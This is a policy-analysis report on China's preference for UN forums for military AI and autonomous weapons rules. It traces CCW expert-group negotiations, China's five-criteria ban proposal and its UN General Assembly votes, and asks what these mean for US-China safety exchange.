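# China's preference for UN forums on military AI, and what it means for safety exchange with the United States

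## The forums where military AI rules are discussed

China holds that international rules for military artificial intelligence (AI) should come from the United Nations system. For autonomous weapons, it mainly favors the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which states ban or restrict particular weapons. China has not joined the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States launched in 2023. But the two governments also talk directly, and in September 2026 they agreed to open a dialogue on AI. There are few other places where rival militaries could handle some safety matters, such as warning each other that a drone has malfunctioned or comparing how they test their weapons. Whether Beijing's preference for UN forums leaves room for such exchange depends on how the forums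 work and on what counts as exchange.

### What military AI covers

Autonomous weapons get most of the attention. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes them as weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The person who switches the weapon on probably will not know who or what it will strike, or when and where, because sensors and software determine that.

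A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) from the CCW states has discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in Geneva since 2017 and has spent much of that time on how to define them. The draft definition in the group's *Rolling text* (2025) covers combinations of weapons and components that can "identify, select, and engage a target". *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that India, Japan and Singapore wanted all three functions in the definition because a looser one might include guided missiles. New Zealand and the United Kingdom, among others, thought that "identify" could make it too narrow. China has its own definition, which is narrower than most. In September 2026 the group agreed on a common description and some basic principles, as Dorian Burkhalter reported for Swissinfo.

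It is hard to say whether anyone has used an autonomous weapon against people. The ICRC wrote in August 2026 that autonomous weapons are already a reality, but Burkhalter notes that in the same month neither the UN nor the ICRC could confirm that the kind that targets people had been used. This may be partly because a strike looks much the same from outside whether software or a soldier chose the target.

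Decision support is a separate field. It covers software that sifts intelligence, proposes targets or ranks options, while a person still gives the order. When UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for views on military AI in 2025, governments listed surveillance, command and control, cyber defence, logistics and training among its uses, according to Bruun and colleagues. Another field is nuclear command, the chain of sensors, people and communications a state uses to decide on and order a nuclear strike. Guterres has urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans will make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

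In the same exercise, governments said they worried about miscalculation, unintended escalation and having less time for targeting decisions. Many saw the danger as greatest where AI supports a decision to use force. For example, a software fault might turn a patrol drone towards a rival's warship. The ship's crew cannot tell whether the turn was ordered, and their own defensive system, built for speed, recommends firing within seconds. They fire, and the other side sees an unprovoked attack, although neither government chose to escalate. A human pilot might have made the same wrong turn, but the crew could have reached the pilot by radio. In *'Machine warfare is coming'*, Yang quotes Robin Geiss, director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, on "AI destabilising the entire system" at a time when the superpowers talk too little about nuclear weapons.

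### Four kinds of forum

Governments take these problems to four kinds of forum.

| Forum | Who takes part | How a text passes | What force it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty body: the CCW | The 128 states that have joined; others may observe | By consensus: no participating state objects | A new protocol binds the states that accept it; reports and mandates carry political weight only |
| Voting assembly: the UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | By majority, two-thirds on peace and security | Recommendations to states; the Assembly can also commission reports and convene meetings |
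| Coalition of the willing: the Political Declaration | Any state that chooses to endorse it | The lead state and its partners settle the text; others endorse it or stay out | A political pledge by those who endorse it |
| Bilateral channel | Two governments | Both agree | Whatever the two decide, from an oral understanding to a treaty |

Consensus in the CCW is more a habit than a written rule. Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, traces it to 1980, when delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. At the 2001 review conference, the president put on record that states had always worked by consensus and that "no decisions have been taken by vote" (United Nations, *Final Document*, 2001). Rosert points to a 1995 UN legal opinion that left the parties free to choose another procedure, and recommends a two-thirds majority. The parties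 have kept to consensus, and some of the largest results in this field have come from elsewhere. The CCW produced a ban on blinding lasers in 1995, but willing states negotiated the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions at conferences outside it. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. In 2021 the convention had 125 parties, and its protocol on explosive remnants of war had 96.

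The four rules look most different from the position of a single state that says no. Russia makes a convenient example.

In November 2026 the CCW states met in Geneva for their seventh review conference, and many of them wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Under the draft at around two on Saturday morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument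 "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

The conference president, Julien Thöni, confirmed the change of verb but spoke of "some countries" rather than one, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Russia was not alone earlier in the week, but it could have blocked agreement by itself, since under consensus "any single country can thwart an agreement" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The states agreed to two more years of work, in 2027 and 2028, on an instrument whose legal form they left open.

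In December 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with Russia and the United States voting against it. Russia could not block the resolution alone because, under *Chapter IV* of the United Nations Charter, each member has one vote and even an important question needs only two-thirds of the members present and voting. Such a vote settles little by itself. The resolution called on the CCW states to complete their work with a view to future negotiations, but Russia could still block decisions at the CCW in Geneva.

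The Assembly also has a wider remit. CCW talks focus on the law of armed conflict, and Bruun and colleagues report that many states welcomed the chance to discuss policing, human rights and the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups in New York. A separate Assembly resolution dealt with military AI in general and scheduled three days of informal exchanges for June 2026. The Assembly's agenda therefore includes decision support and nuclear command, while the GGE's mandate covers only LAWS.

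A state that dislikes the Political Declaration can decline to endorse it, but it cannot block the text or undo other governments' pledges. Those pledges do not apply to a state that stays out, however, and that may be the state whose conduct the others most want to influence. Some governments also told the secretary-general that initiatives outside the UN risk fragmenting the field and could undermine more inclusive efforts. They were referring to both the declaration and the Responsible AI in the Military Domain summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea began.

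Russia has no say in a channel between Beijing and Washington. But China and the United States each have a complete veto, because no majority or coalition can carry the text forward if either walks away.

### Four levels of safety exchange

Bilateral safety exchange means any sharing of principles, warnings, procedures or technical methods between the Chinese and American governments that is intended to make military AI safer. This includes things as different as a joint sentence in a communiqué and a shared database of software failures, so it helps to separate four levels.

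1. Shared principles. Both governments commit to the same general statement, for example that a human will decide on any use of nuclear weapons.
2. Contact during incidents. Officials have a line, and a routine for using it, through which they can say that a system has failed or ask whether the other side's has. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents.
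3. Shared procedures for testing and legal review. Each military explains how it tests a system before fielding it, and how its lawyers check that troops can use the system lawfully. The two may go on to align these steps.
4. Technical methods or data. Engineers pass on ways of detecting or preventing failures, test results, or records of what went wrong.

The levels are ordered by how much each side reveals. A principle reveals nothing about any particular system. A call during an incident reveals one fault, when hiding it may be more dangerous than disclosing it. Test procedures reveal how much error a military will tolerate. Records of failures would be the most useful to a safety engineer, but they would also show an opponent which weaknesses to exploit. Governments do not have to adopt the levels in order, and two states could run an incident line for years without agreeing on any principles.

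One proposal can also involve several levels. According to Yang, Geiss suggested a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds defined by scientists, and wished that the United States and China would take it up. Announcing the moratorium would be a matter of principle, but defining the thresholds would require the two countries to compare what their systems can do, which is the fourth kind of exchange.

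UN texts can do part of this work. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE, told delegates that its report of September 2026 includes measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life and a requirement that the effects of using the weapon can be understood. These provisions cover level 1 and some of level 3, in general terms and for every party at once. But an assembly of 193 states cannot handle incident contact, such as a call at night about a drone.

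### Beijing's stated preference and its possible effects

On 7–9 September 2026, at a preparatory meeting for the review conference, China restated its position. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said, "China supports continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the Convention." The delegate hoped that the conference would reach a "mutually acceptable mandate" through consensus-based negotiations. Eleven months earlier, China had told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the CCW was the most appropriate forum for LAWS and that the UN was the "main channel" for conventional arms control generally, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025).

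Other states share China's preference for the CCW. At the September meeting, Russia called it the best possible platform and Britain called it uniquely suited to the task, and most states still regard it as the right place for the subject. The Chinese statements concern where states should make rules, not whether two militaries may warn each other about a fault. Not every Chinese commentator puts the UN first. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel of the People's Liberation Army, said at Geiss's lecture that China and the United States, as the dominant AI powers, should lead the rule-making, though his remark does not commit the government.

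China's preference for UN forums could affect bilateral exchange in three ways. One is exclusion, where the preference might block the exchange altogether. Chinese officials would then turn down American proposals on military AI and give the forum as their reason, whether relations were good or bad. They would still be willing to discuss the same issues in Geneva or New York.

Under channelling, talks take place, but the UN position shapes them. Beijing might accept principles that repeat the language of UN texts, or an incident line that sets no rules for other countries, while steering anything that resembled a standard towards the CCW. Joint statements would probably mention the UN, and most results would be at the first two levels, with few at the third.

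The remaining possibility is that China's preference for UN forums and its policy on talks with Washington barely affect each other. Talks would depend on the general state of relations, starting after summits and stopping after disputes over Taiwan or chip exports, while China's statements in Geneva stayed much the same. When talks broke down, the recorded reasons would have little to do with the choice of forum.

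Some of these predictions overlap. A bare refusal is consistent with both exclusion and separate tracks, so its timing and the reason officials give are more informative than the refusal alone. The stated reason may be a pretext, because a government that dislikes a proposal on military grounds can always reply that it belongs at the UN. How that government responds when the same proposal reaches the UN is better evidence. Where Washington made no offer, the lack of a result is not evidence about Beijing. At the third and fourth levels, even the absence of any public record proves little, since both governments would have good reason to keep such contacts secret.

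## Autonomous weapons talks in Geneva, 2016 to 2026

China has set out its views on autonomous weapons mostly in Geneva, in papers and statements to the CCW. Since 2016 it has said, in much the same terms, that it supports a binding treaty if states first agree on which weapons the treaty would cover. Under the consensus rule any state, including China, can block that agreement, so it is hard to tell from this position alone what Beijing wants. China's definition of the weapons and its conduct when other states wanted to go further are better evidence.

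### Papers from 2016 to 2022

The Fifth Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decided in December 2016 to set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to the *Final report* (2025) of the yearly Meeting of the High Contracting Parties, the treaty's members. China submitted a position paper to the conference. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has a machine-generated summary of the paper in its entry *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016). According to that summary, China urged states to agree on a definition that emphasised human involvement, wanted international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) to govern the weapons, and supported a legally binding protocol.

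In 2018 China became more specific, supporting a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online essay, calls the definition China proposed that year "somewhat narrow". To count as a lethal autonomous weapon, a system needed five features, one of which was that nobody could stop it once it was running.

At the Sixth Review Conference on 13 December 2021, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented a position paper on military AI in general, from research and development to deployment and use. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Li called it the first proposal of its kind under the CCW. The GGE could discuss only LAWS, so the CCW had no expert group for this broader subject. According to the South China Morning Post, Li also told the conference that great powers in particular should show restraint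 in developing AI weapons, and that China opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority".

*China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (The Next Web, 2021) found no answer in the paper to whether China intended to build such weapons, and called the paper "gibberish". That is harsh on a document meant to start a discussion, but the complaint has some merit. In the quoted remarks, Li asked great powers for restraint but did not name any weapon that China would give up.

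A working paper for the GGE's July 2022 session set out China's position in detail, and most later argument about that position stems from it. That November, Li submitted another position paper, on threats to human dignity and equality from the misuse of AI, according to China Justice Observer's *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI's Military Applications* (2022).

### Five criteria for a ban

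China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. China based its argument on the "killing chain", the steps from observing a target to acting against it. It argued that a weapon may be autonomous at some of these steps without striking indiscriminately, so a general ban could weaken legitimate defence. For example, a reconnaissance drone might be highly autonomous but raise no humanitarian concern, because its autonomy plays no part in killing.

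China listed five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

1. **Lethality.** The weapon carries a large enough charge, or has other sufficient means, to kill.
2. **Autonomy.** No human intervenes or has control "during the entire process of executing a task".
3. **Impossibility of termination.** Once the weapon has started, there is no way to end its operation.
4. **Indiscriminate killing.** It kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
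5. **Evolution.** It learns from its surroundings and expands its functions and capabilities further than people expected.

These are nearly the same five features as in 2018, when they defined LAWS as a whole and a weapon that lacked one of them fell outside the discussion. In 2022 they described only the weapons to be banned, and China added that the classification should not hinder further talks on the definition. Weapons that lacked a feature could now at least be considered for regulation.

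A weapon must have all five characteristics to fall under China's proposed ban. The list alone leaves this unclear, since China wrote that the characteristics should include these five but were "not limited to" them. In the next paragraph, however, it proposed a legal instrument against systems "with all of the five characteristics". Canada raised the point in July 2022, worried that the emphasis on lethality could open the door to non-lethal weapons. China replied that the five features belonged together and that nobody could single one out, as Ray Acheson of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom reported from the session (Acheson (2022), in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*). Because a weapon must meet every criterion, any characteristic that states add to the list makes the ban narrower.

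The result is a very small class of weapons. Humanitarian law already forbids attacks that don't distinguish soldiers from civilians, and a commander has little use for a weapon that nobody can stop and that may attack friendly troops. China suggested the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as the model for a ban. States adopted that protocol before anyone had used blinding lasers in war, so it suits a ban on weapons that hardly exist yet. It prohibits using and transferring the lasers but not developing them, which is also consistent with China's 2018 position. In the working paper, China called only for more "self-restraint" in research and development.

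Other governments were then proposing two classes of weapons too, and their bans were not especially broad either. Acheson reported that Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden wanted to outlaw lethal systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Unlike China, they did not require that a weapon also kill indiscriminately or teach itself new behaviour. They differed from China even more over the weapons that would remain legal. The seven wanted all states to commit to regulating these weapons, with appropriate human control, while China preferred to let each country choose its measures "based on their own national situation".

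### A loitering munition put to the test

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then flies into it. Suppose an army launches one over a district ten kilometres across, for up to forty minutes. Its software searches for air-defence radars, selects one and attacks it without human approval. An operator follows the flight on a screen and can call the drone back by radio until the final dive. In a second version of the case, the operator cannot call it back because the enemy has jammed the radio.

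| Criterion | Radio working | Radio jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy during the whole task | Probably not: the operator chooses not to intervene but keeps control | Arguably yes, from the moment the link fails |
| Impossibility of termination | No | Yes, unless a timer or another built-in limit ends the flight |
| Indiscriminate killing | No: it looks for one type of target | No |
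| Evolution | No: its software does not change in flight | No |

The munition clearly has one of the five characteristics when its radio works. It may have three when the radio is jammed, but China's ban would still not apply. If the manufacturer also removed the recall function and let the software learn in flight, the munition would have four, but it would still be legal because it searches for radars. Even if the software mistook a bus for a radar vehicle in one case out of twenty, the weapon would not meet the remaining criterion of killing regardless of targets, because it would still be trying to hit only radars.

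China described acceptable weapons as "always under human control". People must be able to suspend them at any time, and the weapons must comply with the basic principles of humanitarian law, such as distinguishing civilians from combatants. The munition can meet this description if it has a working radio. The working paper sets no common limit on how long the munition may circle, how large an area it may search or whether it may target people instead of radars, so its use is mostly up to the state that owns it. The operator doesn't have to approve the target and needs only to be able to stop the attack, which may be little use if the munition dives a few seconds after finding something.

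The jammed munition fits neither class. It lacks some of the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, but it isn't acceptable either, because people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time and jamming prevents that. China gave no rule for weapons in between. The gap may be loose drafting in a paper of barely three pages. It still matters, because armies routinely jam each other's radio links, and one of the main reasons to make a drone autonomous is to keep it working without a link.

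### China and the rolling text, 2024 to 2026

From 2024 the GGE on LAWS had a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, collected the proposed wording in a draft known as the rolling text. Agreement on any passage was provisional. The December 2025 version opens with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

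China's part in these negotiations is most visible in the dispute over the word "lethal". Bruun and colleagues report that China and the United States, along with Israel and Russia, insisted on keeping the word in the description of the weapons, arguing that it was in the group's mandate and title. Most other states wanted to delete it. They said that whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it, and that the word could exempt weapons that injure people or destroy objects. China had argued in writing in 2022 that the CCW was never meant to prohibit all conventional weapons and that discussions which strayed from lethality would be harder to keep objective.

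China and the United States were further apart on human control. In a statement that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in October 2024, the Chinese delegation said that AI weapon systems "should remain under human control". The rolling text used a longer phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment". According to Bruun and colleagues, the United States accepted this phrase as useful guidance but denied that existing law requires such control, and India and Israel had reservations about the term. They do not list China among the states with doubts.

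In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement on behalf of 42 CCW states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. France, Germany and Pakistan were among them, but China, the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom were not. The statement asked for rather little, since it placed the negotiations in the CCW, the forum that China prefers, and left open whether the result would be binding. By August 2026 more than 70 states had taken this position, 66 of them parties to the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

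China submitted its next paper two weeks after the CCW's annual meeting of November 2025. *Working paper* (2025) restates China's preference for the CCW and expresses its hope that the GGE will make substantive progress "as soon as possible". It also calls for a balance between military security needs and humanitarian concerns, and for "adhering to consensus-building". It does not mention a treaty on LAWS, although a month earlier, at the General Assembly, China's delegation had again supported one "when the conditions are mature". Much of the paper is about landmines. China has provided demining support to more than 40 countries since 1998, and the paper presents this work as part of China's record as a CCW member.

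The GGE finished its task in early September 2026. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026), its chair later told delegates that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, though the French and US delegations recalled reaching agreement early on Saturday, 5 September. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news article based on the conference documents, gives the fullest public description of the report's contents. The agreed description of a LAWS largely follows the earlier draft. The weapon must be able to cause death, and the description excludes cases where the person who plans or carries out the attack decides on the specific target and time.

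The loitering munition from the example fits this description whether or not its radio works, because no person chose that radar or that moment, so the elements would apply to it. States are to operate such weapons under a responsible human chain of command. They should suitably limit the type of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and make it possible to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against bias in data and AI models, and against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily.

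China could have blocked this report but did not, so it accepted guidance for a much larger group of weapons than its five criteria cover. The concession is limited because the elements are not binding and contain no ban of the kind that the five criteria were written for. The ICRC objected that the GGE had not agreed on the content of any prohibitions or restrictions and had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law, 日本時事新聞 reports. A ban on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict had wide support, but the final text does not include it.

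### The Seventh Review Conference

At the preparatory meeting three days after the GGE's session, China supported new rules and a mandate acceptable to all, but its opening statement did not ask for a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to the United Nations transcript. Sri Lanka asked for one and said consensus should not become an obstacle to progress. New Zealand wanted to move from deliberation to negotiating binding rules. France was more cautious than some of its European partners and hoped for a new mandate "to discuss a future instrument".

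In a paper of 4 November, the United States argued that a non-binding instrument would work best because states could revise it as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it at once without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. On 13 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked in writing for a new protocol on a short deadline. They wanted to settle the remaining disagreements during negotiations instead of repeating the same discussions. A conference document contained another proposal for a protocol, with a later deadline.

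| Proposal or decision | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029, report to the review conference of 2031 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Ireland and four others | A new protocol | Draft for the annual meeting of 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Conference document | A new protocol | Draft for the annual meeting of 2028 | 15 a year |
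| Mandate as adopted | An instrument of undecided legal form | Report to the annual meeting of 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia thought existing law was sufficient, and in September it had offered only to continue discussing "separate questions" about LAWS. It was also in a long dispute over procedure, objecting to observers, including campaign groups, who used CCW meetings to make what it called politicized accusations against member states. On the opening day, 16 November, it blocked the conference agenda over observer rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

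The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and it dropped part of its final declaration, but it did agree on a mandate in the early hours of 21 November, after the late change from "negotiate" to "elaborate". The GGE is to work by consensus for two years on an instrument that sets out how humanitarian law applies to LAWS and how states can implement that law. It will also examine whether states need to codify or develop the law further. In its report, the group is to recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The group's 2027 sessions, from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, will cost an estimated $348,700 in total.

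The new mandate is a modest step forward because the GGE now has to write the instrument itself, rather than collect elements for it as it did under the 2024 to 2026 mandate. The compromise took its deadline from one of the protocol proposals and its number of meeting days from the American paper, but postponed the main dispute.

There appears to be no public record of what China asked for that week. The adopted document does not name the states that objected to anything, and accounts of the conference attribute the obstruction to Russia and the United States. The Singapore broadcaster Channel NewsAsia (2026) blamed the weaker wording on "big arms-producing nations like the US and Russia", which may or may not include China. On the eve of the conference, the director of Stop Killer Robots said that only about a dozen states opposed a binding instrument and named the United States, Israel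 and Russia (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). China could have blocked the result, so it at least went along with it. It is not known whether China helped to find the compromise, quietly resisted stronger language or simply waited.

### Strategic ambiguity, or a treaty for the major powers

Critics describe China's position as strategic ambiguity that earns Beijing credit for supporting a ban while giving up nothing its army wants. Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, makes this case in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), calling the Chinese stance "an undeniably comfortable one with little risk". He argues that the cumulative criteria exclude many systems China is developing, and that they did not change in China's contributions up to 2025. The promise of a treaty when conditions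 are ripe depends on prior agreement about definitions and scope. Mako adds that China reveals very little about how it reviews new weapons for compliance with the law, although he says much the same of other major powers.

One defense of China's insistence on consensus and a narrow ban is that China wants a treaty the strongest militaries will join, and they would not join without these terms. On this view, a strict protocol without the United States and Russia would restrain China and leave its main rivals free. Japan, an American ally, has used a similar argument. In 2024 it told the UN that rules need consensus to be effective in a harsh security environment, and that all countries with advanced technology should take part, 日本時事新聞 reports. However, Japan concluded that the rules should not be legally binding.

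The critics have the stronger case on the definition. If China had kept the ban narrow to win over the other powers, they should have shown some interest, but there is no sign that they did. Russia told the GGE in 2022 that it saw no basis for any "restrictive regimes", and in 2026 the United States still preferred a non-binding text. Both object to any new binding law, however few weapons it covers. The narrow definition has therefore brought a treaty no closer, but it does protect almost every weapon the Chinese military might plausibly want. China may still have kept the ban narrow in case the other powers later changed their minds.

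The charge that China uses the consensus rule to avoid a treaty is much harder to support. The documented obstruction came from Russia, which kept the GGE from meeting formally in March 2022 and blocked the agenda in November 2026. The accounts of these years record no comparable Chinese veto. In September 2026 China also accepted a description of LAWS much wider than its own, so it does not defend its five criteria at every turn. But a state that dislikes a treaty has no reason to use its veto while two others are using theirs. China has so far been able to support binding rules without having to accept any, because Russia and the United States have never allowed the question to come to a decision.

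The statement of the 42 is a better test of the kinder reading, and it counts against it. Joining the statement would not have committed China to a treaty without the major powers, because the United States and Russia would have kept their vetoes throughout the negotiations. China could have asked for talks in its preferred forum, under its preferred rule, and let the other two refuse, but it did not join. In October 2026, China abstained when the General Assembly's disarmament committee called on the CCW states to move to negotiations.

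In 2025, Beijing could still argue that states had not agreed on what a lethal autonomous weapons system was. That argument weakened in September 2026, when the Group of Governmental Experts agreed on a description. If the group has a complete instrument before it in 2028, the argument will be weaker still, and China will have to take a position on a binding protocol or explain which condition is still missing. Until then, one can say only that China would probably accept a treaty on its own narrow terms and has shown little urgency about getting one.

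### What the Geneva papers leave open for Washington

China and the United States both favor the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) as the forum for talks on autonomous weapons. In September 2026 the American delegate called it "the best and most credible forum" for international work on lethal autonomous weapons systems, because it brings together the necessary expertise and "all of the key countries". The two governments disagree about whether new rules should be binding, and China's formal position is closer than the American one to that of campaigners for binding rules. Disagreement over the CCW is therefore a poor explanation for any lack of safety exchange between the two militaries on autonomous weapons.

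China's 2022 paper invites such exchange. For acceptable weapons, it supports "exchanges and cooperation on risk mitigation measures", such as case studies, scenario workshops and exchanges of practice. These come close to shared procedures for testing and review, the third level of safety exchange. China did not say these exchanges had to take place at the UN. The 2025 paper favours Geneva slightly more, since it links "information exchange and experience sharing" to the participation of all states in CCW discussions, though that passage covers conventional weapons in general.

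The GGE's September 2026 report gives China and the United States something more definite to work from. Neither government blocked it, so both have accepted that people must be able to stop an autonomous weapon where feasible and that users need protection against trusting it too much. Their delegations could compare how they do these things without settling whether the eventual instrument will be a treaty. They would still have to decide how much to show each other. A workshop on jammed munitions, for instance, would be useful only if each side explained what its own drones do when they lose their signal.

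## China's votes in the UN General Assembly

In Geneva, China can let other states block an agreement without revealing its own view. That is harder in New York, where the General Assembly records each country's vote on each resolution and often on individual paragraphs. Drafts about weapons go first to the First Committee, the disarmament committee on which all members sit, and about a month later to the full Assembly. An abstention counts neither for nor against a resolution, so China cannot stop one by abstaining, but abstaining records that it did not support the text.

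The table shows committee votes on four drafts about AI or autonomy in weapons.

| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAWS, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Abstained | For |
| AI in nuclear command, October 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 | Abstained | Against |
| Military AI in general, November 2025 | 163 | 5 | 5 | For | Against |
| LAWS, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Abstained | Against |

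The 2023 figures come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, and the 2025 figures come from its *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). The full Assembly adopted all three 2025 texts on 1 December, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The vote was 118 to 9 on nuclear command, 167 to 5 on military AI and 164 to 6 on LAWS. The United States again opposed all three, and China again abstained on LAWS.

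In 2024, the committee approved a second LAWS resolution by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. These totals do not show how China voted. The committee also approved the first resolution on military AI in general that year, which the Netherlands and South Korea initiated and the United States supported. In October 2026, China abstained on that year's LAWS text.

### China's two objections in 2023

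The 2023 text, which became resolution 78/241, was the Assembly's first on autonomous weapons. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them, and put the subject on the next year's agenda, but did not start negotiations.

China's delegate gave two reasons for abstaining, according to the United Nations. One was that LAWS belonged in the CCW and that a new discussion in the Assembly would have a negative impact. The other was that the text confused "lethal autonomous weapons" with "autonomous weapons". So China at least said it feared that Assembly talks would interfere with the CCW.

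Many other governments shared this fear but voted differently from one another. Russia called the GGE the only ideal forum and voted against the resolution. India also voted against it, because it thought a parallel process would duplicate the GGE's work. The United States said it would not support a parallel process or anything else that undermined the GGE's central role, but it voted in favor. Australia, Japan, Poland and South Korea also voted in favor, though they wanted the CCW or its expert group to keep its leading role. South Africa abstained on the paragraph that requested the report, because CCW members had already made their views known in Geneva, but it supported the resolution as a whole.

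Unlike South Africa, China abstained on ten of the eleven paragraphs that the committee voted on separately. It supported the other, which acknowledged the serious challenges that new military technology raises, "including those related to artificial intelligence and autonomy in weapons systems".

Concern for the CCW doesn't easily explain China's vote on one of the ten paragraphs. That paragraph stressed the urgent need to address autonomous weapons "in particular through the Group of Governmental Experts", which is where China wanted the discussion. Nobody voted against the paragraph, and 154 states supported it. China's objection to the wording is a better explanation, because the paragraph referred to autonomous weapons systems without the word "lethal". China has pursued the same dispute in Geneva. Or China may have disliked the resolution as a whole and not weighed each paragraph separately.

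### LAWS resolutions after 2023

The 2024 resolution, 79/62, led to talks in New York in 2025 that were open to all states for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists China and the chair of the GGE among the speakers. Beijing evidently did not think an Assembly discussion was harmful enough to avoid.

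The 2025 resolution, 80/57, is a better test of the fear that the Assembly would bypass the CCW. Its third operative paragraph (operative paragraphs state what the Assembly decides or requests) called on the CCW's members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". This would have kept the subject in China's preferred forum, under the consensus rule. The committee voted on the paragraph separately and kept it by 135 votes to 5, with 13 abstentions, including China's.

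India, Japan and South Korea also abstained on this paragraph, but all three then voted for the resolution as a whole. India's vote is the most telling because its objection had been stronger than China's. It opposed the first resolution in 2023 because of parallel processes, but supported the text two years later.

The separate votes on paragraphs in 2025 show how differently China treated the three subjects. The counts below come from the committee's roll calls.

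| Country | LAWS: 11 paragraphs | Military AI: 14 paragraphs | Nuclear command: 2 paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 abstentions | 14 for | 2 abstentions |
| United States | 7 for, 4 against | 1 for, 5 abstentions, 8 against | 2 against |
| Russia | 6 abstentions, 5 against | 6 abstentions, 8 against | 2 against |

Only Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye joined China in abstaining on all eleven LAWS paragraphs. The United States opposed the resolution but supported more of its paragraphs than China did. The paragraphs the United States voted against included the one on future negotiations and the one that put LAWS on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

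China didn't ask for any of these votes, though. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), the United States, Iran and Russia requested the votes on the LAWS text. China neither led the opposition nor voted with it. Sponsors unsure whether Beijing would fight the resolution could have taken some comfort from that.

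One official document seems to contradict this account. The United Nations' library entry for the resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), lists China and Russia among twelve "additional sponsors". This is almost certainly a cataloguing error, because Russia voted against the resolution and China abstained, both in committee and in the full Assembly. Five of the other listed countries, including Mexico and the Philippines, had already sponsored the draft in committee, so they could hardly have become additional sponsors later. The entry also cites the record of the Assembly's 51st meeting for the list, but the Assembly adopted the resolution at its 52nd. The names probably belong to another resolution.

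One of China's original objections had weakened by the October 2026 vote, because the description of LAWS that the GGE agreed on in September covers only weapons able to cause death. China still abstained when the committee called on the CCW states to move to negotiations. It then went along with the Geneva mandate of November 2026, under which the GGE will elaborate an instrument with no commitment to a treaty. The difference between the two texts suggests that by 2026 China was more concerned about a commitment to negotiate than about which forum held the discussion.

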